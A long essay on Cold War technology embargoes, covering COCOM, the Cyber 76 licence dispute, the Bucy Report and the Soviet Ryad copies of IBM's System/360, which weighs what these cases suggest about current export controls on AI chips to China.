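# Technology substitution under embargo: Soviet computers, Iranian centrifuges and the lessons drawn for AI

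## Embargoes, substitutes and how a technology lag is measured

In a technology embargo, supplier states refuse to let listed goods or know-how go to a target country. Since the late 1940s governments have used embargoes to keep computers, machine tools, nuclear equipment and, most recently, advanced chips away from rivals. The target usually copies the item, smuggles it, designs its own or makes do with something older, and whatever it ends up using is a substitute. The Soviet Union found substitutes for Western computers, Iran for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and India and China for supercomputers and chips. How well those substitutes worked, how late they came and what they cost became relevant again in 2022, when the United States began restricting exports to China of the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI).

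### COCOM

The United States and its allies coordinated the longest of these embargoes through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, where they agreed what to keep from communist states. They settled its framework in November 1949, and it began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members, growing to fifteen by 1953. COCOM was not based on a treaty. The US Office of Technology Assessment, in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), described it as a gentlemen's agreement and doubted that the members had ever put their understanding in writing. Members had no legal duty to follow COCOM's decisions, and COCOM could not punish those that ignored them.

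American money held the group together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, so the United States had less leverage over Western European countries, which by then had more to sell to the East.

COCOM kept a munitions list, an atomic energy list and an industrial list. The industrial list caused nearly all the arguments because it covered dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military applications), such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive items on it without special permission. They could sell others up to a fixed quantity, or freely if the exporting country monitored how the buyer used them. COCOM never published the lists, but outside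 estimates put the number of embargoed items at 86 in November 1949, 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and 118 by July 1958. In the 1970s the figure stayed around 150.

A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to seek a one-time exception. Delegates met weekly in Paris to consider these requests and had to approve them unanimously, so every member had what Marks calls a de facto veto in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*. The United States used it most, but refusals were rare. Members turned down 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977, and the United States had objected in 30 of those 31. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, when computers made up more than half of the total.

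The figures probably understate how much COCOM stopped, because governments kept some awkward cases away from the committee, as the Office of Technology Assessment noted, and firms presumably did not apply for sales they expected to lose. Still, a good deal of listed equipment crossed legally, so a Western computer in a Soviet factory is not in itself evidence of smuggling. Equipment could also be passed on from the country that first bought it. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, points out that only the United States controlled re-exports.

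### The Cyber 76

COCOM first imposed controls on computer sales in 1958, according to Gong's *Computers for China* (2025). For long periods, members were stricter with China than with the Soviet Union, a policy known as the "China differential". By March 1975, computers were the only item to which the differential still applied.

The rules loosened earlier for the Soviet Union. In *Safeguarding Détente*, the historian Mario Daniels (2022) dates the change to May 1971, when President Nixon approved a British firm's sale of large computers to a Soviet physics institute, a sale the United States had vetoed six months before. The approval came with "safeguards". Western specialists could inspect the computers on Soviet soil, the operators had to record every computation for American intelligence to analyse, and the seller limited the stock of spare parts, without which the computers would eventually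 break down. Sometimes Western engineers lived on the site. A Soviet truck factory and the airline Aeroflot both won approval for large American computers on these terms. The travel agency Intourist was refused a bigger system in 1975 but got a licence for a smaller one a year later.

The Soviet Union also wanted a far more powerful computer for its Hydrometeorological Center, one of three world centres in a United Nations weather programme. The center ran its forecasts on a single BESM-6, the largest Soviet computer. In August 1975 the American manufacturer Control Data Corporation applied for a licence to sell it a Cyber 76, which *Time* magazine priced at $13 million. By the measure American licensing officials used, the BESM-6 processed 13 million bits a second, the truck factory's IBM machine 44 million, and the Cyber 76 723.5 million.

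Control Data offered to station two employees in Moscow, who would be the only people to hold the operating software's source code, and to monitor the computer live from the United States. A panel of 26 government experts studied the offer and concluded in June 1976 that no workable safeguard existed. In 1971 an earlier panel had judged that the Soviets would have to secretly divert at least about a quarter of a computer's time to make the effort worthwhile, and that resident foreigners would probably notice a diversion that large. The 1976 panel worried that jobs lasting 100 milliseconds, each too short to detect, could add up to a useful calculation in weapons design, missile guidance or codebreaking.

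Control Data replied that ten hours is 360,000 slices of 100 milliseconds, so anyone stealing that much time each month would have to run 12,000 illicit jobs a day, which would appear in the logs. It also put the computing needed for American "nuclear work" at 450 hours on such a machine, which would take nearly four years at ten hours a month. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument holds only if the centre's legitimate work did not include thousands of short jobs among which illicit ones could be hidden. The Commerce Department refused the licence on 23 June 1977. Daniels finds the company's case strong and links the stricter standard to the cooling of détente.

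### From products to know-how

Some opponents of the sale worried less about stolen computer time than about what Soviet programmers would learn from having the machine. The most prominent was J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, who had chaired a Defense Department task force. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is usually called the Bucy Report.

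Bucy's four panels, on airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, all concluded that governments should prioritise guarding design and manufacturing know-how over finished products. They ranked 17 ways technology passes between countries. The turnkey factory, which a foreign firm builds and hands over ready to run, came first, followed by licences that come with extensive teaching. Selling a product without detailed operating and maintenance data ranked near the bottom, close to trade exhibits. The panels considered reverse engineering, or working out from a finished product how it is designed and made, "rarely an effective technique" for discovering current methods. A finished chip reveals little about the hundreds of small decisions that let a factory make it reliably, and any know-how that comes with a product is at least as old as its design.

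If that is right, countries that work from bought or stolen specimens should stay behind for a long time, and countries with foreign teachers should catch up fast. The panels relied on their members' experience and offered no measured cases. Most members came from firms that sold high-technology products and so stood to gain from freer product sales. Bucy also applied the rule inconsistently. The report advised lifting controls on most products, but in 1977 Bucy told the Senate that Control Data was "selling know-how" and opposed the Cyber 76 deal, arguing that using an advanced computer is itself an education.

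The Defense Department adopted the report's recommendations in August 1977, and Congress wrote some of them into the Export Administration Act of 1979. Controls expanded as a result. As Lind and Mastanduno describe in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), defence officials listed critical technologies in fifteen broad areas, and know-how proved much harder than products to classify as civilian or military.

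COCOM lasted little more than two years after the Soviet Union dissolved. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, its looser successor, COCOM's members, by then seventeen, agreed in The Hague on 16 November 1993 to end it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. The Arrangement has no named target country, and its members cannot veto one another's exports.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Nuclear exporters formed their own club, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, after India set off a nuclear explosion in May 1974. The group's *Why was the NSG created?* says the explosion showed that buyers could misuse technology they had received for peaceful purposes. The main exporters began meeting in London, and in 1978 they published common rules for selling reactors, fissile materials, and equipment for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. They did not meet again until 1991. By then inspectors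 had uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had got round the rules by buying unlisted dual-use goods and using them to build the listed equipment itself. In response, the group added a second list in 1992, for dual-use goods. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* gives machine tools and lasers as examples.

### Substitutes, lags and costs

Iraq's purchases show how wide the choice of substitutes can be, since a country that cannot buy a part may still be able to buy the tool that makes it. Substitutes nevertheless come in four basic kinds:

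- A copy, such as the Soviet bloc's Ryad mainframes, modelled on IBM's. A machine built to behave like a foreign model, usually so that it can run that model's software, is a clone.
- A smuggled original, such as the milling machines that Japanese and Norwegian firms sold to the Soviet Union in the 1980s, against COCOM's rules, for making quieter submarine propellers.
- An own design, such as the BESM-6.
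- An older technology in larger quantity, as when a laboratory that cannot get one fast computer divides the work among several slow ones.

In practice, buying and copying mix. Bohdan Szuprowicz, an adviser to American computer firms, told *Time* that Moscow seemed to be buying single examples of the best Western computers it could legally get, to use as models for its own.

The same article put Soviet computing three to ten years behind American, "depending on the segment of technology". A range that wide is hard to use without knowing how the lag was measured. The simplest measure is the first-delivery lag, the number of years between the first delivery of an original and the first delivery of its functional equivalent in the target country. It is easy to date, but it does not distinguish between delivering one working machine and having an industry that produces them. The volume-adjusted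 lag adds the years a country loses by making the substitute in small numbers or to a poor standard. An invented case shows the difference.

| Milestone | Supplier country | Target country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First machine delivered | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| 1,000 machines delivered | 1972 | 1980 | 8 years |
| 1,000 machines in reliable use | 1972 | 1982 | 10 years |

The first-delivery lag is six years. After first delivery, the supplier took two years to get 1,000 machines into reliable use and the target took six, which brings the target's volume-adjusted lag to ten years. Slow production caused two of the four extra years, and machines that did not work properly caused the other two. Such extra years are a sign of weak absorption, the ability to put an acquired technology into reliable production and spread its use.

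The choice of 1,000 is arbitrary. A threshold of 50 machines would give a smaller gap, and a small country may not need 1,000 units of any technology. But a measure of the Soviet lag should account for volume. Daniels cites a CIA estimate that Soviet factories made 800 computers in 1970 while American companies made 16,000. He also cites an estimate that 5,000 to 6,000 computers were in use in the Soviet Union, compared with about 63,000 in the United States.

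The same lag in years also produces a larger performance gap in a field that improves faster. If performance doubles every two years, a country six years behind has machines one-eighth as fast as the leader's, and a country ten years behind has machines one thirty-second as fast. In a field that has stopped improving, a substitute that arrives six or ten years late performs as well as the leader's technology.

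Replacing embargoed technology takes money as well as time. *Time* reported that the Soviet Union put $10 billion into its computer industry between 1970 and 1975, but the cost of substitution is only the part of such a sum that exceeds the price of buying abroad, and a large country would have wanted some computer industry anyway. A substitute may also perform worse. American meteorologists found Soviet numerical forecasts consistently poorer than their own and blamed mainly the lack of a big enough computer. Reliability matters too, since a fast machine that stands idle half the week for lack of spare parts does half the work, and a smuggled one comes without a service contract. The diversion of engineers is the hardest loss to quantify, since people who spend years reproducing a foreign design are not designing anything new.

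How much a lag matters depends on what the owner wants the technology for. A fixed target is a capability that stays just as useful however far others advance. The standard example is a first atomic bomb, which is no less destructive for being decades behind the newest designs. A moving target is a capability whose value depends on staying close to an advancing frontier, such as a computer that has to compete on the world market. A ten-year lag delays a fixed target by ten years, after which the embargo has lost its main effect, but it can mean permanent inferiority when the target is moving. The same machine can serve either kind of target. If the Soviets had used a Cyber 76 to help design a workable warhead, it would have served a fixed target. Using it to break American codes would have served a moving one, because the Americans could keep improving their codes.

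Attributing any of a measured lag to an embargo requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. The target might have been just as late with free access to the original, because its factories were poor or its managers had no reason to adopt anything new. Marks gives export controls a critical part in the West's victory in the Cold War, and remarks that visitors to Russia after 1989 found a society resembling early-1950s America. That resemblance is evidence of a long lag, but not of its cause. Lind and Mastanduno think the controls plausibly contributed to the West's lead, but that their share is difficult to separate from that of other causes. They suspect that the Soviet economy's inability to absorb and spread the technology it did obtain accounted for more of the lead.

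## Three explanations of what embargoes achieve

Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy's own problems held it back more than the embargo did. Others think the embargo itself gained the West several years. A third view is that refusing a country a technology eventually strengthens it, because the country builds an industry to replace what it used to buy. The historical record has not settled the argument, and *From CoCom to Dot-Com*, a history of the computer embargo, concludes that COCOM's effectiveness is hard to determine.

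### Denial buys time

Defenders of export controls usually claim that controls will slow a determined rival, not that they will stop it. In the 1980s the Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* described the purpose of the American controls as preserving "lead time" over the Soviet bloc. Lead time matters because weapons take years to develop. If one side always gets new electronics five years before the other, it can keep its weapons more advanced even if the other side eventually obtains everything. Evidence that computers were smuggled therefore does not refute the argument if they arrived late.

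*Hard Then, Harder Now* reports two expert judgements from the period that support this view. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on the Soviet electronics sector contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Philip Hanson, who wrote an authoritative study of how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capability because it helped delay Soviet progress. Galeev and Sastry write more bluntly that "for all intents and purposes, it worked".

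None of the three shows how much of the lead was due to the embargo. Mountain's estimate of two to five years covers the whole lead, and "contributed to" could mean most of those years or a few months. Mountain also ran the programme and so had a stake in it. Hanson had no such stake, so Hanson's "probably" deserves more weight, but Hanson gives no number. Galeev and Sastry partly retract their verdict at the end of their article, where they treat COCOM's results as mixed.

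More recent writers apply the argument to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) credits export controls with helping to make catastrophes involving weapons of mass destruction rare, and proposes similar controls on AI chips because computing power is the dominant factor in AI performance. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips would in theory let the Chinese developer DeepSeek serve over 800 million users a month, a scale it considers out of reach for Chinese labs without the H200s.

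As often stated, the argument is too easy to defend, because supporters can say the controls are working if the target lags and blame poor enforcement if it catches up. It becomes testable only when they name a technology and a number of years, as Mountain at least began to do.

### The target's own economy decides

In *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, written for the RAND Corporation, Gustafson (1981) studied what happened to foreign technology after it reached the Soviet Union. To benefit from such technology for long, a country has to get it working, spread it beyond one or two showcase plants and then build on it to make its own advances. If the country only gets it working, the equipment is already out of date by the time it runs, and the country soon has to import again. Gustafson judged that the Soviet Union's internal obstacles "dwarf" the effects of the most stringent embargo the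 West could devise.

Absorbing imported technology is also expensive. Gustafson cites Western experts who thought that every ruble of imported equipment required about five rubles of supporting investment, in infrastructure and training, before it worked properly. On that estimate, the equipment was about a sixth of the total cost, and an embargo on it did not affect the Soviet Union's larger problem, which was absorbing the technology.

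In *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Hoover History Lab, 2023), Levin, Hsu and Cho make the same case using computing as their example. In 1985 a modern computing centre needed hardware and software engineers, data analysts and technical managers, as well as people to train them and maintain supplies. They call obtaining the equipment "virtually trivial" compared with finding and managing those people. Their main historical evidence is that the gap between Soviet and American technology did not close between 1969, when the United States relaxed its controls, and 1979, when it tightened them again.

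Lind and Mastanduno emphasise how much restricted technology the Soviet Union obtained. A National Academies panel that reviewed American intelligence in 1987 called the Soviet acquisition effort massive, well financed and frequently effective. If the Soviet Union could get what it wanted and still fell behind, the embargo can hardly have been the main cause. Even Galeev and Sastry, who think COCOM worked, say the critical Soviet problem was how ministries allocated and spread the technology once they had it.

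The evidence from 1969 is weaker than it looks, however. The leader kept advancing, so the Soviet Union had to advance just as fast to stay the same distance behind, and without the looser controls it might have fallen further back. The United States was also a minor supplier. According to Gustafson, it exported $183 million of high technology to the Soviet Union in 1979, about a tenth of the combined total from West Germany, France and Japan. The effect of a change in American policy alone is therefore poor evidence of what full access would have done.

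People who hold this view disagree about China. Levin and colleagues think it has a milder form of the Soviet problem, with weak links between universities and business, which may preserve the American lead better than any export restriction. Lind and Mastanduno think Chinese firms absorb foreign technology very well. Later events support Lind and Mastanduno's view. Levin and colleagues wrote in April 2023, before DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled American ones despite using fewer and less advanced chips.

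### Denial builds the rival's industry

James Lewis, who helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, argues in an article for the think tank CEPA that since the 1980s American officials have underestimated other countries' ability to find substitutes. An embargo helps local makers much as an import ban does. While the best foreign product is on sale, local customers buy it and local makers get little practice. An embargo removes that competitor, so customers turn to local makers and the government has a reason to subsidise them. Lewis expects chip controls to end in "a stronger Chinese AI and chip industry".

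Lewis's examples include satellites, drones and processors. After the United States blocked exports of satellites and their components, European governments subsidised their own component makers, which then advertised their products as free of American controls. Lind and Mastanduno report that the American share of the world satellite market fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005. When the United States refused to sell it drones, Turkey built an industry that now competes with the American one. Lewis says attempts to keep China two generations behind in processors led it to invest more in making its own.

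These cases mix two kinds of harm, lost American sales and stronger adversaries. When European firms take customers from American ones, the United States loses money, but no adversary necessarily becomes stronger. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, written in COCOM's last years, complained mainly about the commercial harm. It argued that refusing a licence sends the business to a foreign competitor, and cited an estimate that the system cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year. Europe and Turkey also had an easier job than a country under a broad embargo, because they could buy most of what they needed on the open market while they replaced the few items Washington refused. Lewis's list also has a selection problem, because a country that was refused something and never built an industry would not appear on it.

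Lewis concedes that controls can make an opponent's programmes more expensive and its products worse, and counts controls on the know-how behind military jet engine components among the few successes. Lewis goes further in an earlier CSIS commentary, *The End of Export Controls*, writing that blocking sales of chip-making equipment "set China back years", while blocking sales of chips only sped up Chinese efforts to make them. Lewis would sell China the chips but withhold the means of producing them. This is close to the Bucy Report's rule, which also prioritised controlling production know-how over controlling products. Lewis therefore objects less to embargoes in general than to embargoes on the wrong things.

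Others share the worry. The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* finds that restrictions have accelerated Chinese investment and workarounds, and that they may be reducing what American firms can spend on research. Lind and Mastanduno suggest that scarcity may be accelerating Chinese innovation. They quote an executive in Taiwan's chip industry who expected the controls to force Chinese firms to become more creative with the resources they had.

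### How far the explanations fit together

An embargo can reduce what a country can use while increasing what it can make. An AI developer that cannot buy the best foreign chips has to train its models on worse ones, which causes the delay that defenders of controls want. It then orders from a domestic chipmaker, which is what Lewis warns about. The same embargo can therefore look like a success to someone who examines only the models and a failure to someone who examines only the chipmaker.

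The two effects also appear on different timescales. Lind and Mastanduno expect controls to work best in the short term, before the target has adapted and the coalition of suppliers has weakened. A five-year delay followed by a stronger competitor would fit both Mountain's account and Lewis's. Whether the delay would be worth facing a stronger competitor later depends on how the supplier uses the five years.

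How soon the competitor appears depends on how well the target can absorb technology. Gustafson saw the clearest case for controls where Soviet skills were already high, especially in military industries, because those industries would learn the most from anything they obtained. Lind and Mastanduno draw nearly the opposite lesson, and are pessimistic about controls on China because Chinese firms are so capable. I think both are right, because a skilled target loses more when the supply stops but also replaces it sooner. Gustafson allowed for this by calling controls in such sectors at most "a limited holding action".

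This also explains how Lind and Mastanduno can blame the Soviet economy for the Soviet lag, fear that controls are strengthening China, and still support some controls. In *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, a 2025 Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Mastanduno says controls can make only a modest contribution but are worth the effort if the list of controlled items stays short. Lind believes controls have already given the United States some time.

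The explanations still disagree about whether copying narrows a technology gap or keeps it in place, whether embargoed countries were limited by their access to technology or by their ability to absorb it, whether an embargo can long prevent a country from reaching a fixed technical goal, and whether denying a country technology leads it to build an industry it would not otherwise have built.

### Does copying narrow a gap or fix it?

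The historian Chris Miller, whose *Chip War* Lind and Mastanduno draw on, argues that copying kept the Soviet Union behind, because the technology had moved on by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western plant. If that is right, an embargo can preserve the lead even if it leaves a country free to copy, and a country that chooses to copy will stay behind.

Suppose, for example, that a country's own designs run ten years behind the leader's and it switches to copying, which takes six years from the release of each original. The gap narrows to six years and stays there unless the copying time changes. To get closer, the engineers have to copy each generation faster than the last, or begin a new design before they have seen the leader's.

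Testing these explanations therefore requires lags for at least three generations of the same technology. Lags of six, five and three years would show that engineers were learning from the work, while a constant lag of six years would support Miller. Rising lags would suggest that the originals were becoming more complex faster than the copiers were improving. Each lag has to be measured the same way, because a country can shorten its first-delivery lag while its volume-adjusted lag grows.

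Single estimates of the American lead over the Soviet Union can be misleading. Lind and Mastanduno report a Defense Department calculation, based on documents from a KGB insider, that Soviet acquisitions cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 in the mid-1980s. But Mountain, at the same department, had put the lead in electronics at two to five years in 1978. Either the two estimates measured different things or one of them was badly wrong.

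Copying does not always end in dependence, either. In the interview, Lind points out that observers once dismissed Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as mere copyists and turned out to be wrong. But those countries traded freely with the firms they copied, which an embargoed country cannot do.

### Was access or absorption the constraint?

If the main constraint was access to foreign technology, tighter enforcement would have widened the Soviet lag and free trade would have narrowed it. If the main constraint was the ability to absorb that technology, neither would have changed the lag much. These explanations are hard to separate because an embargo can produce what looks like poor absorption. Gustafson's best example of learning is a Soviet truck plant that kept a rotating group of engineers at the American firm Pullman, where they picked up skills in maintenance, costing and quality control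 through long working contact. A plant that gets smuggled machines without such contact will probably run them badly, and an outside observer might then blame the Soviet system for a failure that the embargo partly caused.

The most useful comparison is between plants with the same equipment. If a Soviet factory with legally bought Western machines, spare parts and foreign instructors still produced far less than its Western counterpart, the cause was poor absorption. If output fell short only in plants that lacked parts and instructors, access mattered more than Lind and Mastanduno allow. Counting stolen blueprints or smuggled computers cannot settle the question, because getting one specimen does not provide a steady supply.

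Differences between industries in the same country also help test the explanations. Gustafson found that Soviet military industries learned well from foreign technology and most civilian industries learned badly, although both faced an embargo. This supports the absorption explanation, though the military also had first claim on scarce materials and skilled people. Civilian industries did absorb some technology. In a later chapter, *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin*, Hanson writes that the country drew part of its economic growth from absorbing and spreading technology already in use elsewhere.

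### Can an embargo keep a fixed target out of reach?

An embargo can only delay a country's progress towards a fixed target, unless the country gives up. Defenders of controls can reply that a delay of fifteen years may be enough, because in that time a government may fall or a negotiation may succeed. They can also argue that the expense will deter some states from trying. Lewis, who is sceptical of most controls, still considers those on nuclear and missile technology important for slowing Iran and North Korea.

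*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the rarity of catastrophes, which is weak evidence for this. Most countries without nuclear weapons never seriously tried to build them, and many had signed treaties against doing so or were protected by an ally's arsenal. It is more informative to look at states that wanted the capability, could afford it and were refused it, and to ask how many succeeded and how much longer they took than states with willing suppliers. If a programme ended, it also matters whether it ended for lack of the refused parts or for another reason, such as a war or a political bargain.

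Embargoes tend to weaken over time, because a fixed level of capability becomes easier to reach as ordinary technology improves. In the 1990s the United States restricted computers and chips above a threshold measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Lewis recalls that performance rose so steadily that officials had to keep revising the threshold, and that buyers could get around it by combining chips that fell below it. Mastanduno describes the same problem under COCOM. If a string of personal computers came close to the capacity of a banned supercomputer, officials had to either restrict a product on sale everywhere or accept the loophole. An embargo meant to deny a fixed capability therefore has to cover more and more ordinary goods to stay equally effective. The best evidence that denial can last would be a restricted item that remained hard to make for decades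 and had no ordinary substitute.

### Does denial create an industry that would not otherwise exist?

Lewis's argument depends on what the target would have built if its suppliers had kept selling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) dates China's pursuit of technological independence to an "indigenous innovation" strategy launched in 2006, so by its account the 2022 chip controls did not create the ambition. Lewis's claim could still be right, because the processor restrictions Lewis blames began in the 1990s.

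China's other industries are harder for Lewis to explain. Lind and Mastanduno note that China accounts for 80 percent of the world's solar cell exports and supplies 80 percent of its lithium-ion batteries. No comparable embargo pushed it into either business. China can evidently build a leading industry without an embargo, but an embargo might still make it build one sooner. If so, investment should jump after the embargo, and by more in the embargoed products than in similar ones still on sale. Local customers should also start buying from suppliers they had previously rejected.

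Governments do respond to controls. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, a thesis on the 1960s, argues that changes in Western controls produced corresponding changes in Soviet technology policy. Gustafson's work gives a reason to expect this, since easy access to Western technology seemed to relieve the pressure on Soviet leaders to reform. But changing policy is not enough to create an industry. Lind compares a few advanced chips to a concept car. A country has a chip industry only when its firms produce near the frontier, in the quantities their market demands and with a high share of chips that work.

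Resumed sales would be especially revealing. An American rule allows case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, up to half the number already bought for use in the United States (CNAS 2026). If Chinese customers returned to Nvidia and orders for domestic chips collapsed, that would show the embargo had been keeping local makers in business. If customers chose to stay with domestic chips, those makers could survive without the embargo, though Beijing could make the result hard to interpret by telling firms what to buy.

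## The Soviet copies of IBM mainframes

In 1970 American companies made twenty times as many computers as Soviet factories. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) put total output for 1955 to 1969 at 5,200 computers in the Soviet Union and 90,000 in the United States. Soviet computers were built mainly for science. Of 1,220 installations the CIA could identify, 49 percent were in research institutes and 14 percent in government offices. The machines handled calculations fairly well, but their memories were too small for large files of records, and their printers, card readers and tape drives caused most of the breakdowns.

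Soviet users also had trouble sharing programs. Factories built computers in batches of about 20 and did much of the work by hand. No two Ural-2 machines were exactly alike, so a program that ran on one might fail on the next. Customers who got no service from the factory did their own repairs, which sometimes changed the circuits and made programs even harder to share.

IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, was a family of mainframes, the large central computers on which organisations process their records. Every model could run the same programs, so a customer who outgrew one could move to a bigger one without rewriting anything. By 1971 the System/360 had the world's largest collection of programs, and Soviet planners wanted to use those programs.

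### Choosing IBM's design

In 1966 the Soviet government ordered a study for Ryad ("row"), a family of compatible computers with speeds from 10,000 to 1 million operations a second. The study went first to the institute of Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the BESM-6. The institute's staff doubted the value of the System/360 and of compatibility itself. In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician A. A. Dorodnitsyn recommended adopting IBM's design so that the new computers could run IBM's software. Viktor Przhijalkovskiy, Ryad's chief designer from 1977 to 1990, recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* that nobody proposed an alternative.

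V. K. Levin led the preliminary design and became deputy chief designer. In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, Levin writes that nobody in the country was then seriously trying to develop an original operating system, the software that manages a computer's memory, files and attached equipment and runs its other programs. Copying IBM's would provide one immediately. Dorodnitsyn told officials in 1969 that Soviet software was at about the level American software had reached in 1960. Soviet mathematicians had also found that System/360 programs needed only a third to two-thirds as much memory as similar programs on Soviet machines.

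Lebedev disagreed. Levin's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* summarises comments Lebedev wrote in 1967, arguing that large and small computers would do different kinds of work, so there would be little need to move programs between them. He wanted more small computers, and terminals through which distant users could share the large ones. Other critics doubted that Soviet engineers could achieve compatibility without steady access to IBM's documents, and suggested improving on the design instead. Some found copying degrading, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973).

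A second dispute, in 1969, was about which foreign design to follow. Bashir Rameev, who was in charge of Ryad's software, proposed switching to the System 4 of the British company ICL or the 4004 of the German company Siemens. Both firms built their machines under licence from the American company RCA, and the designs closely resembled IBM's. Unlike IBM, ICL and Siemens were willing to help. ICL was already selling to the Soviet Union, and Holland (1970), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Volume 4, No. 9*, valued one sale of four System 4 installations at nearly $5.7 million.

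Rameev's opponents replied that they had already prepared many documents for the IBM design and that the allies had agreed to it. They also thought IBM's software was better and that they could get it despite the embargo. In December 1969 the minister of the radio industry, after consulting Lebedev, Dorodnitsyn and others, decided to stay with the IBM design. Rameev left the project, as did Mikhail Sulim, the deputy minister who had supported switching away from IBM.

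That meeting confirmed an earlier choice, although it is usually given as the origin of the programme. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalled that about ten years earlier a senior official of the Academy of Sciences had leaked a plan to follow the System/360, which would be around the time IBM announced it.

Levin considers the dispute unimportant because the designs were so alike. But he and Przhijalkovskiy both backed IBM, and Rameev's point about help holds even if the designs were similar. Rameev's plan offered something like the licences with teaching that the Bucy Report ranked so highly, while Soviet engineers could not learn how to run a computer factory from IBM's manuals. It is uncertain whether ICL or Siemens would have been allowed to teach them. Levin adds that the Soviet government never provided the foreign currency for a licence in time, and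 that both companies later fell further behind IBM.

### Dividing the work

Ryad became a joint programme of the Soviet bloc in late 1968, when Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland agreed to take part. The CIA described them as reluctant. They had computer plans of their own, and all but East Germany held licences for Western designs that would not be compatible with Ryad. The computers carried the letters ES, for "unified system" in Russian. Four models in the first generation, Ryad-1, followed IBM's design closely:

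| Model | Designed in | Operations a second | Rough IBM counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1020 | Minsk | 20,000 | 360/30 |
| ES-1030 | Yerevan | 70,000 | 360/40 |
| ES-1040 | Karl-Marx-Stadt, East Germany | 250,000 | 360/50 |
| ES-1050 | Moscow | 450,000 | 360/65 |

Bulgaria also built the ES-1020 and specialised in disk and tape drives, and Poland worked on the ES-1030. Hungary and Czechoslovakia insisted on some independence. The Hungarian ES-1010 used a French design, and neither it nor the Czechoslovak ES-1021 could run System/360 software properly.

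A Soviet planning official said that 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 technicians and workers took part. The American computer industry employed about 172,000 people in 1972.

### Reproducing the machine

Programs depend on a computer's instruction set, the list of basic operations its processor can carry out, and on the formats in which it stores data. Two computers that execute the same instructions in the same way can run the same program, even if their circuits are completely different. The Ryad designers therefore started by adopting IBM's instruction set and its eight-bit byte, the unit of storage that holds one character. The BESM-6 used six bits per character, and the Minsk-32, a widely used data-processing computer, used seven.

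At this stage the designers needed descriptions of IBM's machines more than the machines themselves, and many descriptions were easy to find. IBM had to publish manuals for its customers, and Soviet bookshops sold translations of some of them. Soviet intelligence collected documents that IBM did not publish. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concluded that IBM's technical information, open and proprietary, helped the designers more than getting and studying its hardware. In 1970 some Soviet programmers were still travelling to East Germany to practise on a System/360. The Moscow institute that led the programme got its own second-hand System/360 running in 1971, the year the ES-1020 passed its tests.

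An IBM machine was of limited use as a model because the designers had to rebuild the circuits from Soviet parts. IBM's System/360 used hybrid circuits, which combine separate components in one package, while Ryad used integrated circuits, mostly modelled on an American series. Most of these computers carried out each instruction through a microprogram, a short built-in sequence of steps. IBM had timed its microprograms to its own circuits, which caused trouble because the Soviet circuits worked at different speeds. The CIA saw signs that engineers had tried to use IBM's microprograms unchanged in the ES-1020, which may be why the first machines failed. The engineers eventually wrote new microprograms that produced the same results as IBM's.

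The ES-1050 used a faster type of circuit, which ran extremely hot, on boards with 12 layers of wiring. American designers seldom used more than four layers for a similar number of components, because each additional layer meant more rejected boards. The CIA suspected that Soviet engineers had read the many Western articles praising multilayer boards and had not noticed when American enthusiasm faded. The Soviet Union built only 87 ES-1050s, and some barely worked, or did not work at all, for long periods after installation.

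In 1974 Polish engineers finished the ES-1032 outside the joint plan, and their machine showed how much depended on parts. They used the full range of the Texas Instruments circuits on which the main Soviet series was based. Przhijalkovskiy reports that the ES-1032's processor, memory and input-output channels fitted in one cabinet, while those of the Soviet ES-1022 and ES-1033 needed three.

| | ES-1032 (Poland) | ES-1022 (USSR) | ES-1033 (USSR) |
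|---|---|---|---|
| Development finished | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 |
| Operations a second | 180,000 | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| Power needed (kVA) | 23 | 25 | 40 |
| Floor space (square metres) | 80 | 108 | 120 |

Since all three machines had the same architecture, Przhijalkovskiy attributes the Polish success to better components. Besides different circuits, the Poles had used denser boards and chips for the main memory, which were also components. Programme rules forbade foreign components that had no Soviet equivalent, and officials argued at length before admitting the ES-1032 to the family. The Soviet Union never imported it.

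### Adapting the software and matching the disks

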